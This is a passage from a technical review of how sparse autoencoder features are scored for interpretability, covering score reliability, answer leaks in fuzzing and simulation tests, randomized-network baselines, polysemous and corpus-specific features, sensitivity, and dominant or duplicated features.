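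Short tests probably explain much of the remaining noise. The paper describes simulation as a prediction for every token, but under its printed prompt the model gives one number per text. If the code follows the prompt, each score is a correlation over a small number of texts. With 20 texts and no real relationship, these correlations would have a standard deviation of 0.23 by chance. Detection used up to ten passages of each kind, so one wrong answer usually changes the score by 0.05. In the draw experiment, the standard deviation between features was about the same size.

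Averaging several draws helps. If the noise in different draws is independent, the reliability of an average over m draws is

m·ICC / (1 + (m − 1)·ICC)

Detection would need five draws on Pythia-160M and 14 on Apertus-8B to reach 0.5.

Small tests also produce ties, which make lists of top features unstable because the choice among tied features is partly arbitrary. On Pythia-160M, detection had an ICC of 0.75 across the two explainers, yet the explainers' top-ten lists shared only about one feature.

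Fuzzing is the only score that changed substantially with the wording, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. But its average AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.57 throughout their experiments. A test this close to chance measures few real differences between features, so little in its scores can repeat when the wording changes. Their wrong items seem to have been activating passages with the wrong tokens marked. EleutherAI had already found in 2024 that its scorer mostly failed to reject such items. Scores might repeat better if the wrong items were unrelated passages.

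### When a change of corpus should change the score

Low agreement between corpora isn't always a fault. A feature for legal citations may be clear on court documents and rarely active on code, and its score should reflect that. One Pythia feature responded to bacteria and infections in ordinary text, but its explanation was about computer viruses when the corpus was code. Each description may be accurate for its corpus.

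The ICC was also poor between the Pile and C4. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise because they regard both as general web text. Sampling noise is probably the main reason, but the Pile also contains code and academic papers, so specialization may play a part. Rerunning the scores on different samples from one corpus would show how much disagreement is due to sampling alone.

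### Pipeline against architecture

The paper's main claim is that the pipeline affects scores more than SAE architecture does. In its variance decomposition, draws accounted for 50% of the variance for simulation on Pythia-160M, and architecture for 2%. For detection on the same model, the corpus accounted for 60% and architecture for 1%. Architecture's largest share was 15%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounted for 46%.

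These shares probably exaggerate the problem for anyone comparing two SAEs. Features of different SAEs can't be matched one to one, so the architecture share can only reflect differences between whole sets of scores. The other shares seem to include noise in individual features' scores, and most of that noise cancels in an average. With 250 features and a standard deviation of 0.3, the average has a standard error of only 0.02.

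Shifts that affect all features don't average out, and they can be as large as the differences that papers report between architectures. On Apertus-8B, one SAE averaged 0.62 on detection in the explainer experiment and 0.70 in the wording experiment, even though the corpus and the explainer were the same. That difference of 0.08 equals the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of three architectures. Differences between architectures also depended on which scoring method was used. On Pythia-160M, a standard SAE beat a Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size, by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, but the two scored the same on fuzzing.

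### A stability check and what to report

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a check to run before interpreting any difference in scores:

1. Choose one factor to vary. The default is the random draw, which is cheap to repeat and often the least stable.
2. Run the whole evaluation several times and change nothing else.
3. Compute the ICC across features. Below 0.5, treat the scores as unreliable.
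4. Compute the average top-k lift over all pairs of runs. If it is below 2, don't expect the list of best features to reappear in another run.

Their own five-draw test on Pythia-160M took about 6,000 language-model calls. Passing the check doesn't show that a score is valid.

The lift threshold is too low for choosing individual features. With 250 features and lists of ten, two runs pass if their lists share a single feature. Someone who plans to study the ten best features should want at least half of them to reappear, which means a lift of 16.

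Their reporting checklist has five entries:

- the corpus, with its size and domain
- the number of activating examples and how they were selected
- the number of draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one stability measure

A paper should also name the scorer, which is missing from this list. Van der Ben and colleagues kept it fixed, but earlier studies found that the choice of scorer affects the scores. The paper should also report the numbers of activating and non-activating test passages, since they determine how much one wrong answer affects the score.

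### Marks that reveal the answer

Repeatability checks can't detect a fault that is present in every run. A scorer that ignored the explanation and only counted marked tokens would give a feature the same score whichever explainer or wording a researcher used, so its ICC would be perfect for both.

Chen found that counting marks would work very well on the fuzzing items behind the scores stored on Neuronpedia. In an activating passage, the code that builds these items marks only the tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. In a non-activating passage, it marks n random tokens, where n is the average number of tokens with any activation per activating passage, rounded up. Because many active tokens fall below the 30% threshold, the non-activating passages have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

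This differs from the published descriptions. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page says random tokens are highlighted "with the same proportion" as in activating passages. In EleutherAI's 2024 description, n was the average number of marked tokens, which would at least have matched the averages.

Suppose LATE is also weakly active, at 0.2, on the word before each expression for being overdue. Each activating passage then has two active tokens but only one mark, and each non-activating passage gets two marks.

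| Passage | Marks | Answer of the rule "yes, unless there are two marks" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library asked about a long «overdue» book | 1 | yes | yes |
| He brought her a somewhat «belated» gift | 1 | yes | yes |
| She «planted» beans beside the «fence» | 2 | no | no |

In one of the stored runs, every activating passage has one mark and every non-activating passage has two. A rule that only counts marks therefore answers all 25 items correctly, and it would do so even if the explanation were "Korean recipes".

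Over 1,001 stored runs for 500 GPT-2 features, this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them by rerunning the scoring code. The reruns reproduced the stored order of the items every time, which is good evidence that the rebuilt marks are right.

The rule has one unfair advantage because it is given n, which a scorer would have to guess. A version that isn't given n finds the largest number of marks on any passage in a run and answers "yes" for each passage with fewer. This version reached 0.902 on 500 new GPT-2 features, against 0.844 for the stored scorers. On 27 runs for a Gemma model, its lead was too uncertain to show that it does better.

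Current versions of delphi have a different flaw. In Chen's reconstruction, they always mark the token at index 24 of the 32-token window in non-activating passages. Only 4% of activating passages have a mark there, so a rule that checks just that position scored 0.978.

### Position and order

The passages in a simulation test have no marks, but the way researchers cut them can reveal where the activation is. Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 examples are 17 tokens long and centered on the strongest activation, which is on the ninth token in 91% of activating examples. Suppose a test has 20 such passages with activation 1 on the ninth token and 0 elsewhere, plus five passages with no activation. Predicting 1 on the ninth token of every passage and 0 elsewhere would give a correlation of 0.89, whatever the feature means. On the real examples, this rule gave an average correlation of 0.73.

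The third cue is the order of the passages. OpenAI's released simulation data for GPT-2 XL neurons lists each neuron's five most activating passages before the others. For 400 neurons, predicting 1 throughout the first five passages and 0 everywhere else gave an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 didn't see this order, so it couldn't have used the cue. But the result shows that a simulator can score well just by telling strongly activating passages from random ones, without knowing which token is active.

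A correlation over all tokens can be split to show how much comes from each skill:

r = r_w·√(1 − η²)·√(1 − η̂²) + r_b·η·η̂

r_w is the correlation between real and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between their passage averages, weighted by passage length. η² is the share of the variance in the real activations that is between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. The first term measures success at finding the right tokens, and the second measures success at finding the right passages. Counting the second can be legitimate, since a good explanation should identify the right passages, but a single pooled number doesn't show how much of the score comes from it.

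### Do the scorers use these cues?

A language model doesn't necessarily exploit a cue that a rule can exploit. The most direct test is to remove the cue and score the same items again. Chen did this by giving each non-activating passage the marks of an activating one and repeating the fuzzing test with Llama 3.1 70B. Balanced accuracy, originally 0.861, changed by −0.001 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.003), so Llama's score evidently didn't depend on the cue.

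The gap between two Gemma dictionaries also changed by only 0.004, much less than the published gap of 0.03. This is weaker evidence that published rankings are safe, because Llama didn't reproduce the published ordering with either set of marks. A second scorer, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.028 higher on the GPT-2 features without the cues, but the code couldn't read the answers from a quarter of its calls.

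One warning sign in the stored answers is that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often within the same run when the central token had no mark. Such passages may simply be harder, but Llama's acceptance rate on them fell by only 4 points. Neither model was less likely to accept activating passages that had as many marks as the non-activating ones, so there is no sign that they counted marks.

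Training a scorer on such data is riskier. Chen trained a small model to predict active tokens in Neuronpedia's stored passages. It scored 0.526 with explanations and 0.438 when trained without any, so most of its score didn't require an explanation. The text itself probably contributes to the score too, since some words activate features more often than others.

### Do they change the ranking of features?

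A cue that raises scores may raise them all equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Chen tested this with 49 features and Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. Jev simulated each feature on the stored, centered passages and on passages cut from natural text at random positions. Chen decided in advance to report harm if the scores on stored passages tracked the ninth-token rule clearly better than the scores on natural passages.

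The rank correlation was instead higher with the natural passages (0.73) than with the ninth-token rule (0.51). Jev's average fell from 0.48 on the stored passages to 0.33 on the natural ones, but a follow-up experiment indicated that this was due to longer passages, not the loss of centering.

However, the test might have missed a real problem. On synthetic rankings, it detected harm only when the position cue determined at least 60% of the score. Chen also planted a cue in real passages by repeating the central token. In 200 trials with half of the features altered, the test never detected harm. But this cue raised the scores while hardly changing their order, so there was little to detect, and it remains unknown whether the test would detect a real reordering.

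Neuronpedia's rankings could therefore be sound even though how high a single score is on these items is poor evidence about the explanation. A fuzzing score of 0.84 is well above chance, which is 0.5, but below the 0.97 achieved by counting marks.

### Repairing the test

Four changes deal with most of these problems:

1. **Match the marks.** Give each non-activating passage the mark positions of an activating passage of the same length, and use each set once. Any rule that reads only marks then has a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5. On the 500 GPT-2 features, matching reduced the mark-counting rule from 0.969 to 0.499.
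2. **Cut windows at random offsets.** Choose where the strongest activation will fall before cutting the passage, with every position equally likely. Then check that a fixed-position prediction scores close to zero. In Chen's natural passages, the center rule scored 0.003. Joining several centered snippets doesn't work, because the peaks then lie at the centers of the pieces.
3. **Shuffle the explanations.** Score each feature again with another feature's explanation. Jev's correlation on the natural passages fell from 0.331 to 0.013, so it was clearly using the explanation.
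4. **Report the best explanation-free rule beside every score.** Choose the candidate rules beforehand, since the best of many rules tried afterwards will look too good. For simulation, report the within-passage part of the correlation as well.

Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if the scorer beats the best simple rule, such as counting marks, when given the real explanation but not when given a shuffled one. This standard is strict enough to reject Llama's score of 0.861 on the original items, where counting marks reaches 0.969, even though Llama's score did not change when the marks were matched. A failure therefore means that the items can't show whether the score reflects the explanation, and the remedy is to rebuild them before discarding the scorer.

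Shuffling explanations is the easiest control to add to an existing pipeline because it needs no new passages. EleutherAI included a random-explanation baseline in 2024. In later tests by Paulo and colleagues, explanations of the wrong features scored close to chance, so their scorer gained little from cues alone. This control tests whether a score depends on the right explanation. Researchers can test whether it also depends on a trained model by using networks with random weights.

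Intruder detection can't use this control because it has no explanation to shuffle, but it may have a similar leak. Active tokens are often next to each other, while Paulo and Belrose mark random tokens in the intruder, and these will usually be scattered. On the stored GPT-2 fuzzing items, a rule that accepted a passage only if its marks formed one unbroken span scored 0.924. A researcher can test intruder detection for this leak by replacing every word with the same placeholder, keeping the marks, and asking the judge to find the intruder. If accuracy stays well above 20%, the judge can identify the intruder from the marks alone.

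## Features that look coherent and score too well

A feature can get a high score for a shallow reason even when the test leaks no answers. The feature may respond only to a single word, or the test may leave out the cases where the feature fails. These two faults need separate checks.

### Networks that have learned nothing

The most direct way to find out how much a score owes to training is to score features from a network that has had none. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on five versions of each Pythia model:

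- the trained model
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a copy with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each original weight matrix
- the same kind of copy, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
- the noise control, in which a token enters the trained model as a different random vector each time it occurs

Llama 3.1 70B then explained 100 features from each SAE and performed the fuzzing test. On Pythia-6.9b, the scores for the trained model and the three untrained or randomized versions overlapped, while those for the noise control stayed near chance. Detection scores were similar. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored further below the trained one. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding, as reported by Heap and colleagues, that automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

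The noise control suggests that the high scores arise because each token still enters a randomized network as the same vector every time, a regularity that only this control removes. The random layers scramble the vector for " Stark", but in much the same way each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for it. One such feature, from layer 20 of a fully randomized Pythia-6.9b, activated most strongly on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

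Token entropy did separate these cases, because only the trained model had a clear group of features that, like LATE, had both high entropy and high fuzzing scores.

A randomized network may also preserve sparse structure from its input. Suppose the input x is a weighted sum of a few columns of a matrix D, so that x = Dz, where z is sparse. Multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same z on new directions, so an SAE could recover z from either x or Wx. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random layers can create sparse structure that the input lacked. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

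The paper argues that a high average score doesn't show that SAE features reflect learned computation. It doesn't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Its evidence comes from one model family and one text collection.

To check for inflated scores, researchers can run the same pipeline on a randomized copy of the network and report both averages. With 100 features from each network and a standard deviation of 0.15 between features, the difference has a standard error of about 0.02, so a gap of 0.03 would be weak evidence of a real difference. They can also compare the two networks separately for features with low and high token entropy, since an advantage among high-entropy features can disappear in the overall average.

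### Random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the trained language model and randomize part of the SAE instead. They compare ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- **Frozen decoder:** the features' directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
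- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine when each feature is active are random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

For the interpretability test, GPT-4o mini explained 200 features per SAE and classified 50 activating and 50 random passages for each, so chance is 0.5. The headline average of 0.87 for the restricted SAEs, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, comes from the soft-frozen decoder, so it doesn't show that random features are almost as interpretable as learned ones.

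That baseline is less random than it looks. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any target at right angles to the start. In the model's 2,304-dimensional activity, the best of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.1 with a given target. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given concept's direction will almost never fall within any feature's permitted range, but a feature can move a long way towards the concept without reaching it.

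A detection test depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines train the encoder freely, so the frozen encoder is the relevant control for interpretability scores. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

A high score doesn't show that a feature's decoder direction is right, which matters for steering. Thirty percent of 200 features is still 60, so a researcher with a random encoder could fill a page with clear-looking examples. A few impressive features are therefore no evidence for an SAE unless the paper explains how they were chosen.

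The interpretability scores come from a single run. On the other measures, the baselines did not fully match ordinary SAEs, which were significantly better at reconstructing activity in all 30 comparisons, at recognizing labelled concepts in 21 of 30, and at editing facts in 20 of 30. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

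Embedding scores need a random control too. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) scores vectors taken from a model's weights by listing the vocabulary tokens that best match each vector and averaging the cosine similarity of those tokens' embeddings. The logit lens makes this list by comparing the vector with the vocabulary directly, while the tuned lens first applies a correction learned for that layer. For the control, the researchers shuffled the entries of the weight matrices.

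| Rows of one type of weight matrix in Pythia 125M | Real weights | Shuffled weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.080 | 0.069 | 0.011 |
| Tuned lens | 0.163 | 0.153 | 0.010 |

The tuned lens doubles the interpretability scores of the real weights, but almost all of the increase comes from the lens, because meaningless vectors made by shuffling the weights gain just as much. The paper says the gap between real and random vectors is consistently larger with the tuned lens, but its results show this for only five of the eight kinds of vector. For the one kind of matrix whose scores it plots in full, most vectors were no more interpretable than random ones, and a small minority scored far higher.

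The remedy is to run shuffled or random vectors through every step of the pipeline and report the difference between their scores and the features' scores. A baseline computed with one lens, embedding model or corpus isn't valid for another.

### Is a single-token feature a failure?

There is a good case that these high scores are correct. A feature that is active exactly on the word "papers" is interpretable whether the network is trained or random, because a person can describe it in two words and predict its activity almost perfectly. Heap and colleagues note that a random network still does something simple, such as preserving the structure of its input, and that an SAE may be describing this faithfully. On this view, the mistake is to treat the scores as evidence of learned computation.

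The reply is right about individual features. Single-token features can also matter to a trained model, since Cho and colleagues found that switching them off usually lowered the model's score for the matching token.

A high average score isn't evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses if the same pipeline gives a similar average on a randomized network, which has no concepts. Papers often cite such averages as evidence. To support the claim, a researcher needs either a clearly higher score on the trained model than on the randomized network or an experiment that changes the features and measures the effect on the model's output.

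The reply also depends on the explanation identifying the token, but the published explanation of the "Stark" feature describes nouns for individuals or entities that possess something or have authority over it. A reader who trusted that label would learn nothing true about the feature. A simple safeguard for any feature with entropy near zero is to replace its explanation with "the token X" and score it again. If the new explanation scores as well or better, it should be the label.

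### One word, several senses

Another feature from the randomized network was active on "Christian", both in Hans Christian Andersen's name and in a passage about Christian leaders. This is a real example of BANK. The passages share a token, but someone using the feature to find text about religion would also get text about Andersen.

Minegishi and colleagues built a test for this problem. It has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". In half of the pairs the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and in the other half it has different meanings. The procedure has four steps:

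1. Run both sentences through the model and the SAE.
2. On the shared word, find the feature with the highest activation in each sentence.
3. Compute recall, the share of same-meaning pairs in which both sentences have the same top feature.
4. Compute specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs in which the top features differ.

Neither recall nor specificity means much alone. An SAE that activated features at random would almost never repeat one, so its specificity would be close to 1 and its recall close to 0. An SAE with one feature per word would have a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0. The useful measure is how much more often the top feature repeats when the word's meaning stays the same than when it changes.

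| Publicly released SAE for | Same top feature, same meaning | Same top feature, different meaning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 32 points |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% | 4 points |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 70% | 4 points |

With 556 pairs of each kind, a difference of 4 points is within sampling error, so the top features of the Pythia and Gemma SAEs gave almost no information about which sense a word had. The table doesn't show that GPT-2's features are better in general, because the Gemma SAE uses activations from layer 20 and the other two use activations from layer 4 of models with different depths. When Minegishi and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of GPT-2 small, specificity improved from around the sixth layer onwards.

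The paper's preferred summary, the F1 score, hides how weak some results are. An SAE whose top feature depended only on the word would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. The Pythia and Gemma SAEs scored 0.59 and 0.60. One of the paper's own SAEs, which uses the JumpReLU activation function, scored 0.67 with a recall of 0.995, almost exactly what a feature that depended only on the word would get.

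Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the test looks only at the strongest feature, which may not be the one that carries the meaning. An SAE that represents "bank" with a strong feature for the word and a weaker one for finance would fail the test, even though the information about the sense is there. A failure is therefore better evidence about the strongest feature than about the whole SAE.

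One way to check a single feature is to collect sentences that use its main word in each of its senses and compare how often the feature is active for each sense. With ten sentences about money and ten about rivers, BANK would be active in all twenty, while a feature for financial banks would be active only in the ten about money. A language model can write the sentences, but a person should confirm that each one uses the intended sense.

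### A pattern that belongs to the corpus

BERT's neuron 221 seemed to respond to something different in each text collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations for illusions of this kind.

One reason a feature can look coherent and score too well is that each dataset covers only a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could identify which of the four datasets a sentence came from using BERT's sentence vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region of the vector space in each dataset.

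Another possible explanation is that neighboring sentences in BERT's vector space tend to be about similar things. The top ten sentences for a direction may share a topic because they lie in the same neighborhood, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. To test this, the researchers compared the similarities among a direction's top sentences with those between each top sentence and its nearest neighbors. The overlap was 0.026 for directions in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others. The difference was statistically significant, but both overlaps are so small that the neighborhood effect can be only part of the explanation.

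People also differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, and another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

In a separate measurement, the researchers sorted sentences by a neuron's activation, divided them into five groups, and checked whether the frequency of a given word steadily rose or fell across the groups. This happened within one dataset for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, but in all four datasets for only 1.9%. Some directions do have a meaning that holds across corpora, but a trend in one corpus doesn't reliably identify them.

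A few unusual sentences can also make many units look coherent. In the Quora dataset, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. Removing them didn't eliminate the illusion, but counting how many different passages appear across a whole dictionary's top lists is still worthwhile.

These neurons have some value on every sentence, whereas an SAE feature is inactive on most text. The study therefore doesn't establish how common the illusion is among SAE features. The check is the same for both:

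1. Write the explanation from activating examples in one corpus.
2. Test it on activating and non-activating passages from another.
3. Count how often the feature is active in the second corpus.

If the feature is rarely active on the second corpus, the explanation remains untested. If it is often active on passages that don't fit the explanation, the pattern was specific to the first corpus. An explanation of neuron 221 based on the Quora questions would fit none of the neuron's top Wikipedia sentences, so the explanation's balanced accuracy on them would be about 0.5.

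A pattern in a feature's strongest activations can also fail to hold at weaker ones within a single corpus. Suppose an explanation fits every passage in the top tenth of the feature's activation range, one in ten of the other activating passages, and no non-activating passages. Its balanced accuracy would be 1.0 in a test on the strongest examples but 0.60 in a test that sampled evenly from the whole range. Evaluations should therefore report the share of activating passages that the scorer recognizes at each level of activation, which requires nothing extra if the test already samples by decile.

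### Features that miss most of their cases

A feature can be active only on passages that fit its explanation but inactive on most of them. This barely lowers its score on ordinary tests. Suppose LATE were active on only one in five expressions for being overdue, and one passage in 200 contained such an expression. All its activating examples would fit the explanation, and only about 0.4% of random non-activating passages would contain an expression it had missed. The balanced accuracy would be about 0.998, even though LATE would miss 80% of the passages that fit.

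Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure the missing part without using an explanation:

1. Collect 15 activating examples, ten of them the strongest and five sampled in proportion to activation. Keep ten tokens on each side of the active one.
2. Ask GPT-4.1 mini to write ten new texts with the same properties.
3. Run these through the model. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it is active.

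Leaving the explanation out of the prompt matters because a vague one would produce texts that should not activate the feature. In early trials, adding automated descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, most of the features tested had high sensitivity. Sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with the SAEBench interpretability score. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

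The paper says many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but 82 is only 6%, and some of those probably scored low by chance. A feature that is active on 80% of suitable texts has about a 3% chance of being active on five or fewer out of ten. It has almost no chance of being active on two or fewer, so the 23 features that scored that low are real failures if the generated texts were suitable.

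Blind human ratings suggest that texts that failed to activate a feature still resembled its true examples. Annotators rated 79% of the 62 failures "indistinguishable" from the examples, close to the 83% for 24 texts that did activate the feature. They rated only one failure as unrelated.

Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million, and the same trend appeared in seven SAE designs. Explanation scores usually rise with dictionary size, so a researcher who chose a size by detection alone would tend to get less sensitive features. One likely cause of the drop in sensitivity is feature absorption. When an SAE has features for both mathematics and algebra, sparsity favors keeping the mathematics feature inactive on algebra, because the algebra feature already covers it.

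The figures cover only the more common and simpler features. Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens, and features that often stopped activating when the examples were shortened. This removed 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger one.

Anyone using this check should generate more than ten texts for a feature that matters. High sensitivity doesn't rule out the other faults. A language model shown MIXED's examples would write about chess and cooking, and the feature would be active on both.

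### Mixtures and duplicates among the strongest features

An average over a dictionary gives every feature the same weight, but a few features do much of the work. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* measures this with dominance, a feature's share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs:

ρᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) / Σⱼ fⱼ(x)

The ten most frequently active features accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an input in the typical SAE, and over 30% in some SAEs.

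The paper argues that features should form a set of atomic interpretable units, ideally with one feature per concept and one concept per feature. To test whether each feature represents only one concept, it divides features into quarters by dominance and runs a ranking test on each sampled feature. A language model reads the feature's explanation and three passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range, then tries to order the passages by activation. The score is the share of perfect orderings, and random guessing gives 17%.

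Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The dominant features scored lower in 65% of SAEs, and the difference was significant in five of seven designs. It persisted among features that were active equally often.

The 2.3-point gap is small, and a feature can score lower without having several meanings. If LATE has the same activation on every passage, nothing distinguishes its middle passages from its high ones, and the judge can get at most half of the orderings right. The ranking test therefore penalizes clear features that are simply on or off. Better evidence for hidden mixtures comes from 210 SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts. In those SAEs, the activations of dominant features were less often confined to a single concept, a result that didn't depend on a language model's judgment.

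A ranking test can reveal a mixture that a detection test misses. If MIXED were strongly active on chess and weakly active on recipes, the explanation "chess or cooking" would pass detection but give no reason to rank chess texts above recipes. An explanation that also included the strengths would pass both tests, so a perfect ranking doesn't prove that a feature has a single meaning.

Duplicate features are a separate problem, because two copies of a clear feature both deserve a high score. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* counts pairs of features whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the typical SAE, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many of these pairings per feature as the average (95% interval 1.51 to 1.74).

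Some of these pairs divide one role between them, which the paper calls sharding. In an SAE on Pythia-160M, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Their decoder directions had a cosine of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations had nearly the same effect on its output. Anyone who examined only one of the features would miss part of what the model does with that direction. In about one in five pairs with similar decoder directions, the two features were active at mostly different positions.

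Two additions to an evaluation deal with both problems. The first is an average weighted by dominance, Σ ρ̄ᵢsᵢ / Σ ρ̄ᵢ, where ρ̄ᵢ is a feature's average dominance and sᵢ its score. If ten features carry 30% of the activation and score 0.6, while thousands of others score 0.9, the plain average is 0.90 and the weighted one 0.81. The second is a list of each feature's closest neighbors by decoder direction, with a count of how often each neighbor is active at the same time as the feature. Features with similar directions suggest sharding if they activate separately, or a plain copy if their activations are the same.

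### Which scores each fault can raise

The table gives the score that a faulty feature can still get from each family.

| Fault | Token entropy (low taken as good) | Embedding similarity | Explanation-based scores | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches one token | Good | Often poor on text | Good | Good |
| Covers several senses of a word | Good | Good | Good | Good, except on the coherent-subset count |
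| Coherent only in one corpus or at high activation | Good if the strong examples share a token | Good | Good | Good |
| Misses most of its cases | Good if it follows one token | Good | Good with random negatives | Good |
| Mixes unrelated meanings | Poor | Good if each meaning has its own topic | Good with an either-or explanation | Middling to good |
| Duplicates another feature | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected, except for discrimination | Unaffected |

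With only activating examples and random text, no family of scoring methods can identify a feature that fails to activate on most instances of its concept. Detection scoring can do so if its negative examples include passages that contain the concept. FADE's clarity measure can too, because it tests the feature on newly written text, but a poor description can lower that score even when the feature is sound.
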